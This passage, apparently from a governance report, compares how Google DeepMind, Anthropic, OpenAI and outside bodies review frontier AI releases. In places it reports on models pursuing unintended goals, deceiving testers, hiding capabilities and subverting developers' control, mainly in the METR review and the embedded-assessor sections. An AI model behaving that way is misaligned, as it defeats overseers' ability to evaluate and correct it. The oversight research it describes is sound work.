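None of the four bodies seems to have a publicly known refusal. The best-known dispute about Google's safety process instead concerns late paperwork.

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, a document summarising a model's limits and safety tests. Within days, anyone could use the model for free. Critics accused Google of breaking promises to governments to publish such information. Google replied that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available.

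Google followed with a short model card in mid-April. Some researchers found it too sparse to be useful, and Google later published more detail. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the commitments it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks.

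Version 2.0 of the framework, then in force, required approval of a safety case only before general availability, which it defined as public release for production use without significant restrictions. Google could therefore give the public a model labeled "experimental" before the approval requirement applied.

Google doesn't seem to have broken that rule, because it later reported that the model hadn't reached any Critical Capability Level, though it had reached an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. Google may well have finished the important tests before the launch, as it claimed. Outsiders still can't tell whether the RSC or the Launch Review forum saw the results in time, or whether anyone proposed waiting.

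Google has since improved on both points. Version 3.1 requires a capability assessment before a frontier model's first external deployment, unless the low-risk exception applies, so calling a wide release experimental should no longer exempt it. When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it published a report on how it had tested the model against the framework and why it considered the model safe to deploy. It also gave the UK AI Security Institute early access and obtained assessments from outside evaluators, including Apollo Research.

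That is better evidence of careful testing, but it doesn't show whether a reviewer objected. It's also a small sample, since in July 2026 Google DeepMind listed only the Gemini 3 Pro report on its frontier safety page.

### What outsiders can verify

Outsiders can check some of Google's reasoning about its models in the framework, the model cards, the annual progress reports and the Gemini 3 Pro report. They can check very little about the people who accepted that reasoning, because Google doesn't seem to publish minutes, votes or charters for any of the four bodies.

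Outside experts may see more, but the GovAI reviewer noted that Google promises to involve them only "as needed" and does not explain when that would be or what they would receive. The reviewer contrasted this with Anthropic's commitment to seek external review of its Risk Reports under certain conditions.

### How earlier attempts at outside review ended

Google and DeepMind have tried several times to give outsiders a role, or DeepMind more distance from its owner. None of these arrangements lasted.

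When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board to oversee how Google used DeepMind's technology. Google never announced who the members were, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the board had any influence.

In 2016, DeepMind appointed a panel of outside reviewers for its health division, which was working with British hospitals. The panel published annual reports and commissioned its own security audit, which made it far more visible than the ethics board. It ended after Google absorbed the division's main team in late 2018. The company argued that a structure designed for a British unit was unlikely to suit a global effort.

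Google announced an advisory council of eight outsiders on 26 March 2019 and dissolved it on 4 April. Thousands of employees had signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and another member had withdrawn. The council never had a chance to give unwelcome advice, so its failure is better evidence of how Google chose the members than of whether leadership would have listened to them.

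**The separate legal structure (2021).** DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating with Google for more autonomy, and one idea was a legal structure like those nonprofits use. Google eventually ended the talks. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* noted that Google was covering the laboratory's large losses and wanted to earn money from its research. This probably weakened the founders' bargaining position.

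The health panel is the most worrying precedent for the RSC. Google ended it through a reorganisation, without having to reject its findings. OpenAI has less freedom to end the SSC this way because it has made promises about the committee to two state attorneys general. Google doesn't appear to have made a comparable agreement about the RSC.

### Google's case for using insiders

Google defends its system by arguing that safety work should be part of building a model, with outside experts adding to it. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) called strong internal governance "essential" and said the same of working with independent experts. It explained that the RSC works across teams to monitor emerging risks and review assessments.

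Having executives do the review has practical advantages. The RSC's members know the systems and have to answer to colleagues if their decision turns out badly, and a chief operating officer can presumably move people or money to fix a problem. Google DeepMind says the council has sometimes prompted new safeguards, such as SynthID, its tool for marking AI-generated content with an invisible watermark. A committee of outsiders that met shortly before each launch would be much less likely to start a project like that.

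The argument is most convincing when engineers can solve the problem without much delay. It is weaker when the only safe choice is to miss an important launch, because the people who would have to insist on the delay work for the executives who want to release the model.

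## Anthropic: the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's safety reviewer is one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who must approve the company's risk assessments together with the chief executive. On paper, this gives the RSO more power than Google DeepMind's council seems to have. But the RSO appears to be a co-founder with a senior research job. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which might check the RSO, usually learn of decisions after they are made.

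### The officer's job

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and appears to be the version in force. It gives the RSO six main duties:

- approve decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments
- propose changes to the policy
- decide how to interpret the policy where its meaning is unclear
- check that major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, are consistent with it
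- oversee how the company carries it out, including whether the work gets enough resources
- receive and deal with reports that someone may have broken it

The officer therefore helps write the rules, interprets them, and judges whether a model satisfies them. A biosafety committee only interprets its guidelines and judges compliance with them, because NIH writes them.

The policy describes the RSO as a "designated member of staff" but doesn't specify who appoints the officer, how long the appointment lasts or who can end it. Presumably the chief executive decides these matters, perhaps with the board. If the chief executive can replace the officer at will, the officer's approval is a much weaker safeguard than it looks.

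An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had staff send anonymous complaints to the RSO, which created a conflict of interest if the complaint was about the RSO. Anthropic has since fixed this problem. Staff can now choose among several recipients, including an executive who doesn't report to the RSO. If a complaint concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board also gets quarterly updates on all complaints, including those Anthropic couldn't substantiate.

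### A co-founder as reviewer

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, became Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. Anthropic said he was succeeding Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, who was then chief technology officer. Anthropic doesn't seem to have named anyone else since, so Kaplan probably still holds the post.

There are good reasons to choose a co-founder as RSO. Kaplan is hard to intimidate, understands the models, and presumably hears about problems early. Kaplan would also still have influence after losing the RSO's job. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that under the plan for Anthropic's stock market listing, seven co-founders, including Kaplan, will jointly control just over half of the general shareholder vote.

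But NIH's recusal rule for biosafety committees would require the same person, as a chief science officer who owns part of the company, to withdraw from nearly every decision the RSO makes.

The money may matter less than it seems, because Anthropic's founders have promised to donate 80% of their wealth, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). That weakens the motive of personal enrichment, though a founder may still want a larger fortune to give away. The research role could be the bigger problem, because someone who has spent months helping to build a model may sincerely find the evidence for its safety more convincing than an outsider would.

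### From a draft risk report to a decision

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, rather than for every release. Each report covers all its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, it has to publish a separate analysis of that model's risks.

The approval process for Risk Reports is the clearest public account of who decides what:

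1. Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff look for gaps and weak methods. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments as well.
3. The chief executive and the RSO decide whether the assessment is adequate, and whether any development or deployment that depends on it can go ahead.
4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the LTBT.

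Ordinarily, then, Anthropic informs the board and the Trust but doesn't need their agreement. They at least receive the staff's criticisms along with the finished report. In 2024, OpenAI promised its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) briefings from company leadership, which could leave such criticisms out.

As an important exception, the board and the LTBT must both approve the report if what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead. In this analysis, Anthropic may argue, as Google DeepMind may, that its own model adds little danger to what competitors have already released.

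Requiring more signatures here is sensible, because the argument gets easier to make as the rest of the industry gets more careless. Google DeepMind hasn't published any similar requirement. But Anthropic's policy has a weakness, since it doesn't specify who judges whether the comparison played a major role. If the chief executive and the RSO do, they decide whether they need anyone else's permission.

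| Decision | Chief executive and RSO | Board | LTBT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary Risk Report | Approve it | Hears afterwards | Hears afterwards |
| Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors | Approve it | Must also approve | Must also approve |
| Change to the policy | Propose it | Approves | Gives advice |
| Choice of an external reviewer | Not specified | Gives advice | Must approve |

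The policy requires the Trust's approval for some Risk Reports, but the board only has to consult the Trust before changing the policy. In principle, the board could therefore remove the Trust's veto against the Trust's wishes, although the Trust could respond by replacing some directors.

The policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the RSO and the chief executive. It requires approval from both, so presumably either can block a decision. That would give the RSO a veto over the chief executive, which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group explicitly lacks. But the policy doesn't require the two to take a dispute to the board, or stop the company from appointing a more agreeable RSO during one. The RSO's veto is probably strong while a well-known co-founder holds the post and much weaker if an ordinary employee takes over.

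The rules are looser for internal use. When Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The next Risk Report must discuss whether earlier decisions to use such models internally were reasonable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the company's review process before internal deployment. But the company may already have relied on a model for weeks by the time it publishes its analysis.

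### What happened to the promise to pause

According to Williams and Freund, the first version of the policy, in 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 2.0 kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

Version 3.0 replaced this in February 2026. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from the more ambitious ones it recommends for the whole industry, and it doesn't promise to follow the recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do useful safety research.

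This is a serious argument, but a company could use it against almost any pause, including one that its competitors might have copied.

The policy still commits Anthropic to delay development or deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
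- **Everyone else is careful.** It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments. It will then delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good.

Neither situation seems likely soon. In the first, Anthropic would need clear evidence about work that competitors keep secret. In the second, a single careless competitor would release it from the commitment. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it is free to pause in other circumstances, as it always had been.

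The change makes the RSO's job harder in one respect. Under the old policy, an officer who wanted a pause could point to a rule that required it. Now the officer usually has to persuade the chief executive or refuse to sign. But the company also has less reason to avoid declaring that a model has crossed a threshold, so it may find it easier to be frank.

There is some evidence of that. In February 2026, before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic disclosed in an amended securities filing that it had met the current threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

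AI meets that threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it is plausibly responsible for doubling the rate of AI progress. Anthropic declared the threshold met after revising the definition in April and again in July, though a suspicious reader might have expected it to revise the definition again instead.

The declaration may not have triggered every safeguard, though. External review of a heavily redacted Risk Report is compulsory only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic can apparently meet the threshold as a company before any of its models does. Zinner points out that the day before the filing, Anthropic had concluded that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. This is compatible with the declaration,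 which concerns where the company's research is heading rather than a single model. Anthropic's planned measures for this stage do include external review, so it may arrange one anyway.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is Anthropic's attempt to give some control to people who don't profit from the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The first trustees included Jason Matheny, the chief executive of the RAND Corporation, and Kanika Bahl, who ran the charity Evidence Action, according to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

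Trustees serve one-year terms, and the existing trustees choose new ones. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined in January 2026, Anthropic said the trustees make these choices "in consultation with" the company. Shareholders therefore can't vote out a trustee, but Anthropic has some say over who joins.

The Trust's main power is to elect directors. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the trustees hold a special class of shares, Class T, which lets them choose a gradually increasing number of board members. The original plan was for the Trust to choose a majority within four years. In October 2026 the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, set out who filled the board's seven seats:

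| Elected by | Seats | Directors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LTBT | 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy |
| Common shareholders | 2 | Dario Amodei (chief executive), Daniela Amodei (president) |
| Investors with voting preferred shares | 1 | Yasmin Razavi |

Jay Kreps had resigned in May, and the Trust still hadn't replaced him by early October. The vacancy mattered because it left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. loops notes that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest in the vote. If the board had split along those lines over a model, Amodei would have won. The Trust could have fixed this at any time by filling the seat.

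Electing directors is also a slow way to stop a release. The Trust would have to persuade its directors to act, or replace them, and the board would then have to overrule management. OpenAI's SSC, by contrast, can require a halt. Popular AI reports that Anthropic's securities filing expressly denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy.

In April 2026, version 3.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy gave the Trust three more direct powers. The Trust can demand a public or private external review of all or part of a Risk Report, must approve the reviewers, and is entitled to regular briefings on matters such as model training, test results and safeguards.

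The right to demand a review is probably the most useful of these, because the trustees don't need anyone's agreement to use it. If they doubt a safety argument but lack the expertise to challenge it, they can have an expert do so. The timing limits what a review can achieve, because the chief executive and the RSO have already made their decision by the time the reviewer comments. Under the policy, the external reviewer gets the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and then has 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing external reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report. The Trust doesn't seem to have announced ever demanding a review.

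### What the securities filing revealed

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for its planned stock market listing, describes a new balance of power:

- **The Trust** keeps its Class T share, and can elect and remove a majority of the board.
- **The seven co-founders** get one Class F share, held through a jointly owned company, with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. These include the election of the remaining directors.
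- **Employees** other than the co-founders get Class E shares, which carry votes only on certain limited matters.
- **Public investors** get ordinary Class A shares, with one vote each.

The founders' share protects Anthropic from investors who want faster profits. The founders would still outvote a fund that bought up Class A shares to force the release of a delayed model. Popular AI reports that if the founders can't reach a majority, their votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders.

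It is less clear how well the Trust is protected from the founders. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. If Kaplan is still the RSO, he would then belong to a group that could overrule the body meant to oversee him. The founders would need employees to agree, and many employees joined Anthropic because of its safety commitments. But OpenAI's staff sided with Sam Altman when its board dismissed him in 2023, and they also had money at stake.

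Before the filing, outsiders knew even less about how the Trust could be changed. loops found nothing in the company's certificate of incorporation that let shareholders override it, and presumed that the procedure was in the trust agreement, which wasn't public. A separate voting agreement that might have restricted which directors the Trust could choose wasn't public either. The size of the majority required matters a lot because, if a few big investors could reach it together, the Trust would depend on their goodwill.

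### The critics and Anthropic's answers

People have doubted the Trust since it was created. In a discussion of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, one participant argued that the board of a public benefit corporation could lawfully dismiss the chief executive for the public's sake, even at great cost to shareholders. A statement that seemed to come from Anthropic's general counsel had suggested otherwise, which the participant took as evidence that the Trust wouldn't be a meaningful check. The worry is reasonable, since directors who believe they can't lawfully dismiss a chief executive on these grounds probably won't try.

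Mowshowitz has a different objection, that the LTBT looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The directors it chose fit that description fairly well. Hastings co-founded Netflix. Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic emphasised his experience of getting more than 35 new medicines through development and approval in a heavily regulated industry. That is relevant, perhaps more than it first appears, but it doesn't equip a director to spot a flaw in an argument about whether a model is deceiving its testers.

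Other critics doubt that any of these arrangements would survive commercial pressure. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that the real test would come when the public benefit becomes costly, according to ABC News. Experts in the same story thought Anthropic had wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. On 18 November, a coalition of scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders went much further in its criticism. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first.

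Anthropic's main reply is that a careful company at the frontier makes the whole industry safer. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competitors copy responsible practices when they see them attracting talented staff, and that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Amodei adds that the company would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely.

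Amodei's assurance may well be sincere, but it doesn't answer the critics' question, which is who could stop Anthropic if its leaders were wrong. The assurance depends on those leaders noticing their mistake. The company's decision to let the Trust order outside reviews is a better answer. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) also ends with a commentary from the Trust, which at least lets the trustees speak publicly. In the report's foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith".

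### The late evaluations of 2024

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted several shortfalls. It had finished one set of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Staff had changed a test of the models' autonomy without updating the policy, although the policy arguably required an update. In one area, the evaluations weren't designed to provide the safety margin the policy required.

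The three-day delay hardly matters. More worryingly, Anthropic admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Leaving these out can make a dangerous model look harmless. Anthropic thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these mistakes, most of which outsiders probably couldn't have found. It responded partly by tracking compliance better and partly by relaxing the rules. It extended the interval between evaluations to six months, explaining that the shorter one had led to rushed work, and loosened the requirement for a safety margin because its methods couldn't reliably measure one. Both changes are defensible, but the company broke a rule, judged for itself that no harm had resulted, and then rewrote the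 rule. The current policy improves on this by requiring a third party to check roughly once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures.

### METR's review of the Risk Report

The August 2026 *Risk Report* was a harder test of Anthropic's reviewers. One section assesses the risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from their known faults was low, and that severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also argued that its safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining harm. The section includes a review of the argument by Claude, which is hardly independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

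The evaluation group METR, which now has employee-like access to Anthropic, published a more useful review on 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

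METR's view is more troubling than simple agreement that the risk is low, because limited capability protects only temporarily. A company that has just said its research is likely to accelerate can't rely on that protection for long.

The review also bears on the judgment of the chief executive and the RSO, who approved the report. They had to decide whether the risk assessment was adequate, and a well-informed outsider later found major weaknesses in it. They may have known about some of these, since the report has a section on limitations, and they could reasonably have thought that an imperfect argument was good enough for models with limited abilities. No public evidence shows that the RSO sent the draft back, or that the board or the Trust asked for changes after receiving it.

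*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) called the company's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. METR's findings fit that description. Anthropic showed METR the withheld examples, which a company that wanted only praise wouldn't have done, but its own process should ideally have caught more of the problems first.

### Who decided on the November delay?

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Smaller research projects would continue. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more powerful AI.

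Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused general releases of new advanced models. The pause would last until Anthropic had improved its filters against misuse.

A strong reviewing body might force this kind of decision on a reluctant company. It came before a training run, when a delay can still prevent a dangerous model from existing. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it, and Anthropic's policy doesn't seem to have required it. For the policy to apply, the company would have needed clear evidence that it was ahead of its competitors, or strong evidence that all of them were being careful.

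The delay was most likely the chief executive's choice. Amodei announced it in a personal essay that also proposed new legislation, and he presented the measures as voluntary first steps towards following those proposals. Anthropic's position also seems to have changed quickly. Mowshowitz took the October securities filing to mean that the company would accept embedded evaluators but would slow down only if the whole industry did. About a month later, it was slowing down alone. There is no public record of a committee finding or a request from the Trust that might explain the change.

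As RSO, Kaplan approves decisions about developing models, so he presumably agreed to the delay and may have proposed it. METR's criticism or the declaration about automated research, both in the previous six weeks, could also have given the board or the Trust a reason to press for a delay, though any such pressure was private.

Either way, the delay is better evidence of caution than of independence. It shows that Anthropic's leadership will make some sacrifices for safety, as OpenAI's did when it paused training in August. But the leadership apparently wanted this delay, so it doesn't show whether a reviewing body could have imposed one. Chief executives can presumably also end the voluntary pauses they start.

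The training delay may also have been a modest sacrifice. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The financial cost of holding back new models could be much larger, especially around a stock market listing.

Anthropic's next Risk Report is due by February 2027 under the company's own timetable. Anthropic could settle much of this by disclosing in the report who first proposed the delay, whether anyone objected, and whether Amodei needs the RSO's approval to start the training run in January.

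## Who outside the company can check the reviewers

A university that ignores its biosafety committee can lose its NIH funding. No agency has comparable power over an AI developer. Two state attorneys general, a California law, a European code and a few embedded assessors (outside evaluators with continuing, employee-like access to a developer) each provide part of the outside oversight. Most of this oversight focuses more on the company's models than on the people who approve those models.

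### Checking a model and checking its reviewers

Suppose an outside tester finds that a newly released model will help a novice carry out a cyberattack. The tester still wouldn't know whether the company's safety committee was careless, managers gave it a misleading summary, or nobody consulted it. To find out, an investigator would need the papers the committee received, the date it received them, its questions to managers, and its decision.

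Outside groups have mostly tested models. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside groups looked at whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive people, plan laboratory work or hack computer systems.

More recently, evaluators have started to assess companies as well as their models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model, for instance whether its monitoring covers every use and how staff respond to an alarm. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whole companies instead of single models. The participating companies shared their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI, and then approved what METR could disclose.

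Evaluating a company's monitoring is different from evaluating its safety committee, because an evaluator could find excellent monitoring at a company whose committee approves everything.

### The attorneys general

California has unusually detailed rights to information about OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Under the memorandum (California Attorney General, 2025), the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is entitled to the contract that creates the committee's approval right and to any material amendments. OpenAI must also give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. Bonta should therefore already know some things outsiders don't, such as how the contract defines the decisions that need approval.

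But California can't veto a change to the SSC just because it has received notice, and the memorandum doesn't specify how much notice OpenAI has to give. The rules are stricter for four other changes, which require at least 21 days' notice:

- a change of control of the company
- a change to its mission
- a material reduction in the nonprofit's special shareholder rights
- a move of either headquarters out of California

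The attorney general can hire experts to review these four changes, and the nonprofit has to pay the reasonable costs. That arrangement doesn't cover changes to the SSC. If OpenAI weakened the committee, California would presumably have to pay for its own advice.

The memorandum also requires members of the nonprofit board's Mission & Strategy Committee to be available for meetings twice a year, and senior people from the company every quarter. OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations. The meeting requirement doesn't cover the SSC's members, although they would be the obvious people to ask about a disputed release. Bonta's office could presumably still raise the subject, since it helps set the agenda.

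If OpenAI breaks the agreement, California can sue in the Superior Court in San Francisco. OpenAI has accepted that court's jurisdiction and can't end the agreement without the state's consent. This matters because the nonprofit's board, which overlaps with the company's, might not want to enforce the committee's rights itself.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, promised to monitor OpenAI quarterly alongside California and to sue if necessary, according to Delaware Public Media's *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures*. She also expected the safety expert on the SSC to report any problems immediately. California's memorandum doesn't require a committee member to do that, so the state may be relying on the expert to report voluntarily.

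It is hard to know how much either office has done since then. Not For Private Gain presumes that the meetings are taking place, but found nothing public about how often they happen or what they cover, and identified no event that had required 21 days' notice. Neither state seems to have announced any enforcement action over the SSC. Quiet supervision can work, particularly when a company is planning an initial public offering and wants no trouble with regulators, but the public can't distinguish it from no supervision.

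### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, applies to large frontier developers, including Google and Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Since January 2026 they have had to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also describe the internal governance that makes sure these reviews happen.

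SB 53 doesn't require a safety committee, let alone one with independent members or blocking power. A council of executives could satisfy the law if the company describes it accurately and does what it has promised.

Only California's attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. That is very little for companies of this size, but an official finding that a company broke its own safety rules could do more damage than the fine.

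SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less, because it holds them to their own promises. Not For Private Gain points out that the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI uses to comply with the law, omits several commitments in the Preparedness Framework. One of these is the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. Managers who bypassed the group would break OpenAI's policy, but not necessarily the framework that California can enforce. The Frontier Governance Framework does commit OpenAI to presenting material updates to the SSC, so that small part of the committee's role may have legal force.

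A dispute over SB 53 has already tested how much the law depends on a company's own reviewers. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI was treating as "High" risk in cybersecurity. The group read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment for such a model, and OpenAI hadn't put them in place.

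OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods. Its tests had found no such ability, and its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

OpenAI may well have been right about the model, but it had written the rule itself, and its answer to an outside complaint relied partly on the judgment of its own advisory group. An outsider would need to see the group's reasoning to know whether that judgment was sound. California doesn't seem to have announced an investigation or a penalty. OpenAI published its narrower framework in May, which may make similar complaints harder to bring.

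Whistleblowers could reveal more about a weak reviewing body. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks. If they reasonably believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, or breaking the law, they can tell the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also have an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter.

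At OpenAI, the SSC's chair should also see these reports, because the memorandum entitles the chair to whatever the company's board regularly receives. The chair would then not have to rely on managers' summaries. OpenAI has had an anonymous hotline since 2024, and its policy at that time confirmed that employees could report to California's attorney general. Under that policy, OpenAI planned to share certain issues with the board's audit committee, but the policy didn't mention a safety committee.

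SB 53's protection is fairly narrow. A salesperson who discovered that a launch had bypassed the SSC might have to rely on other laws. SB 53 also doesn't seem to protect a safety researcher who reports the bypass to a journalist or an embedded assessor.

### The European code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer to requiring an independent reviewer. The EU published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with its AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

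The safety chapter sets out four responsibilities, and a signatory can satisfy this part of the Code by assigning them as follows:

| Responsibility | Who should have it |
| --- | --- |
| Overseeing how the company manages severe risks | A board committee or another suitable independent body |
| Managing those risks | Suitable executives, with named managers below them |
| Supporting and monitoring that work | At least one executive who isn't also responsible for core activities such as research or product development |
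| Checking that the whole system is adequate | Someone such as the head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate |

OpenAI's SSC suits the first responsibility well. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council is less suitable because executives run it, but Google could assign the job to a committee of directors.

The third row is awkward for Anthropic. If Jared Kaplan is still both Responsible Scaling Officer and chief science officer, he holds the combination of jobs that the Code is meant to avoid. Anthropic may have given the monitoring role to another executive, and it could argue that a different arrangement works equally well.

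Signatories to the Code must give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, computing power and information. The SSC's lack of known staff might therefore be a problem in Europe even if it doesn't breach California's memorandum. The Code also asks signatories to give the staff who assess risks enough independence to discourage excessive risk-taking.

Signatories must send the European Commission's AI Office their unredacted frameworks and a report on each model. The report must explain how the company decided to go ahead with the model and whether outsiders influenced the decision. If the company reports this properly, officials learn something about its reviewers.

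The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

These powers are much stronger than California's under SB 53, but the Commission can't fine a company just for how its safety committee is set up, because the Act requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks but doesn't prescribe a board structure. A company that departed from the Code could try to show that it had met the Act's requirements in another way. The Commission doesn't seem to have publicly challenged any developer's reviewing body yet.

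### METR's team at Anthropic

Embedded assessors have little formal power, but they can see things that a regulator might not know to ask for. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Anthropic compared the arrangement to a bank's resident examiners. It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access.

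Anthropic has given six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic can require some redactions in METR's reports but can't veto them.

The power to redact can still matter a lot. Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that might help other developers move faster.

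METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers knew how much they were taking on trust. They couldn't judge the hidden evidence themselves, and METR admitted that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

### OpenAI's four assessors

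OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the company's first programme on 16 November. The programme gives outsiders less access than Sam Altman had promised. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from Transluce, states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

| Assessor | Main task | Known limits on publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
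| Apollo Research | Investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' control | As above, and what employees say needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training | Specific limits unclear, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

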